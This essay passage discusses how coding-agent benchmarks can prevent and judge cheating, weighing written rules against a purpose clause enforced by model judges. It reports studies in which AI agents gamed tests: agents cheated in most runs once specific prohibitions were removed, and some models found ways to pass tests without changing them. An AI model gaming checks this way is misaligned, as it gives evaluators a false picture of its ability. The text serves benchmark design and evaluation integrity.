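The published description would add the conditions that evaluators and entrants have to meet:

1. Each agent attempts every task three times, and all three attempts count. Its harness may not contain information about particular tasks or carry notes from one attempt to the next.
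2. Before each attempt, evaluators remove anything from the project that reveals the existing fix. Afterwards they copy the agent's work to a separate machine and run the original tests, together with some the agent hasn't seen.
3. Three models check every passing transcript against the rules. A person decides the cases they flag, and entrants may appeal.
4. The results list honest passes, violations and other failures separately. An entrant that supplies answers through its harness loses its place in the table.
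5. Programmers in the comparison group have never worked on the software. They get the same files, tools and time as the agents, and no AI assistant.

The agent has no internet access, so its rules don't forbid looking up the published fix. The tests run on a separate machine, which protects them from tampering. Terminal-Bench also does this, and it can regrade old work when it repairs a faulty test.

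A benchmark of everyday programming would need to give agents internet access. Its third rule might allow them to read documentation but not to search for a fix to the bug they are asked to fix. That would be more realistic but harder to enforce, because a reviewer would have to judge the purpose of each search. For example, a programmer who pastes an error message into a search engine may be looking for an explanation and find the fix.

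### Written rules or a judge?

One objection is that no list of rules can be complete. Prasad and colleagues make this point about a different benchmark, whose instructions include several very specific prohibitions that appear to have been added after earlier cheating. When they removed four of these, agents cheated in four of five runs, compared with none of four runs under the full list. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that specific prohibitions work and that someone has to think of them first. In *ImpossibleBench*, some models obeyed the ban on changing tests but found other ways to pass them.

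Phan and colleagues argue that designers shouldn't try to list every prohibition. An interviewer doesn't tell a candidate every way of cheating, and people still expect honest work. A list also turns the task into an exercise in following instructions and hints that someone is checking. This is a good reason to leave some rules unstated in a test of honesty, where the designers want to see what an agent does without being warned, but not in a test of coding ability, where any difference in how agents understand the rules distorts the scores.

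A benchmark can cover gaps in its rules with a purpose clause, a general rule against passing a task without showing the ability it tests. Terminal-Bench's rule on loopholes is one example. An agent acting as a judge examines every passing attempt, submitters can challenge its findings, and the maintainers promised to publish the judge so that entrants could check their own work before submitting it. This approach has something in common with the 1887 umpire's decision to disallow a run because of what baseball is supposed to test.

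A purpose clause covers loopholes that nobody foresaw, but entrants can't be sure how the judge will apply it, and judges make mistakes. The two judging models that Prasad and colleagues used agreed on 93.6% of runs overall, but on a task whose data contained no real pattern to find, one flagged cheating in 11.7% of runs and the other in 21.0%. Evaluators also have to pay for the reviews and hear appeals. The worst mistake would be to penalise an original solution because it isn't the one the designers had in mind.

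Strict rules alone take less work to apply and are fairer to someone who relied on them. But a score obtained through an unlisted loophole remains valid until the designers close the loophole, and each fix makes the list of rules longer. Longer lists can forbid legitimate work by accident, as CAISI's old rule did.

Benchmarks can use both written rules and a purpose clause. A pass that breaks a written rule counts as a violation, and one that only the purpose clause excludes counts as an unintended solution. Both score zero, and after an unintended solution the evaluators add the missing rule to the next version. Terminal-Bench's version numbers show users what each kind of change requires. Users need to rerun the agents after a change to the tasks or the agents' working conditions, but only regrade the agents' work after a change to the grader. A correction to the documentation doesn't affect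 the results.

A purpose clause works less well in a match than in a benchmark. Evaluators can regrade a coding agent's work later, but a professional who has lost to a program can't play it again without knowing what it does. If a referee could annul games for violating the spirit of the match, every loser would have a reason to ask for this. Organisers should therefore put more effort into the written rules beforehand, and accept a result they didn't foresee if both sides followed those rules.
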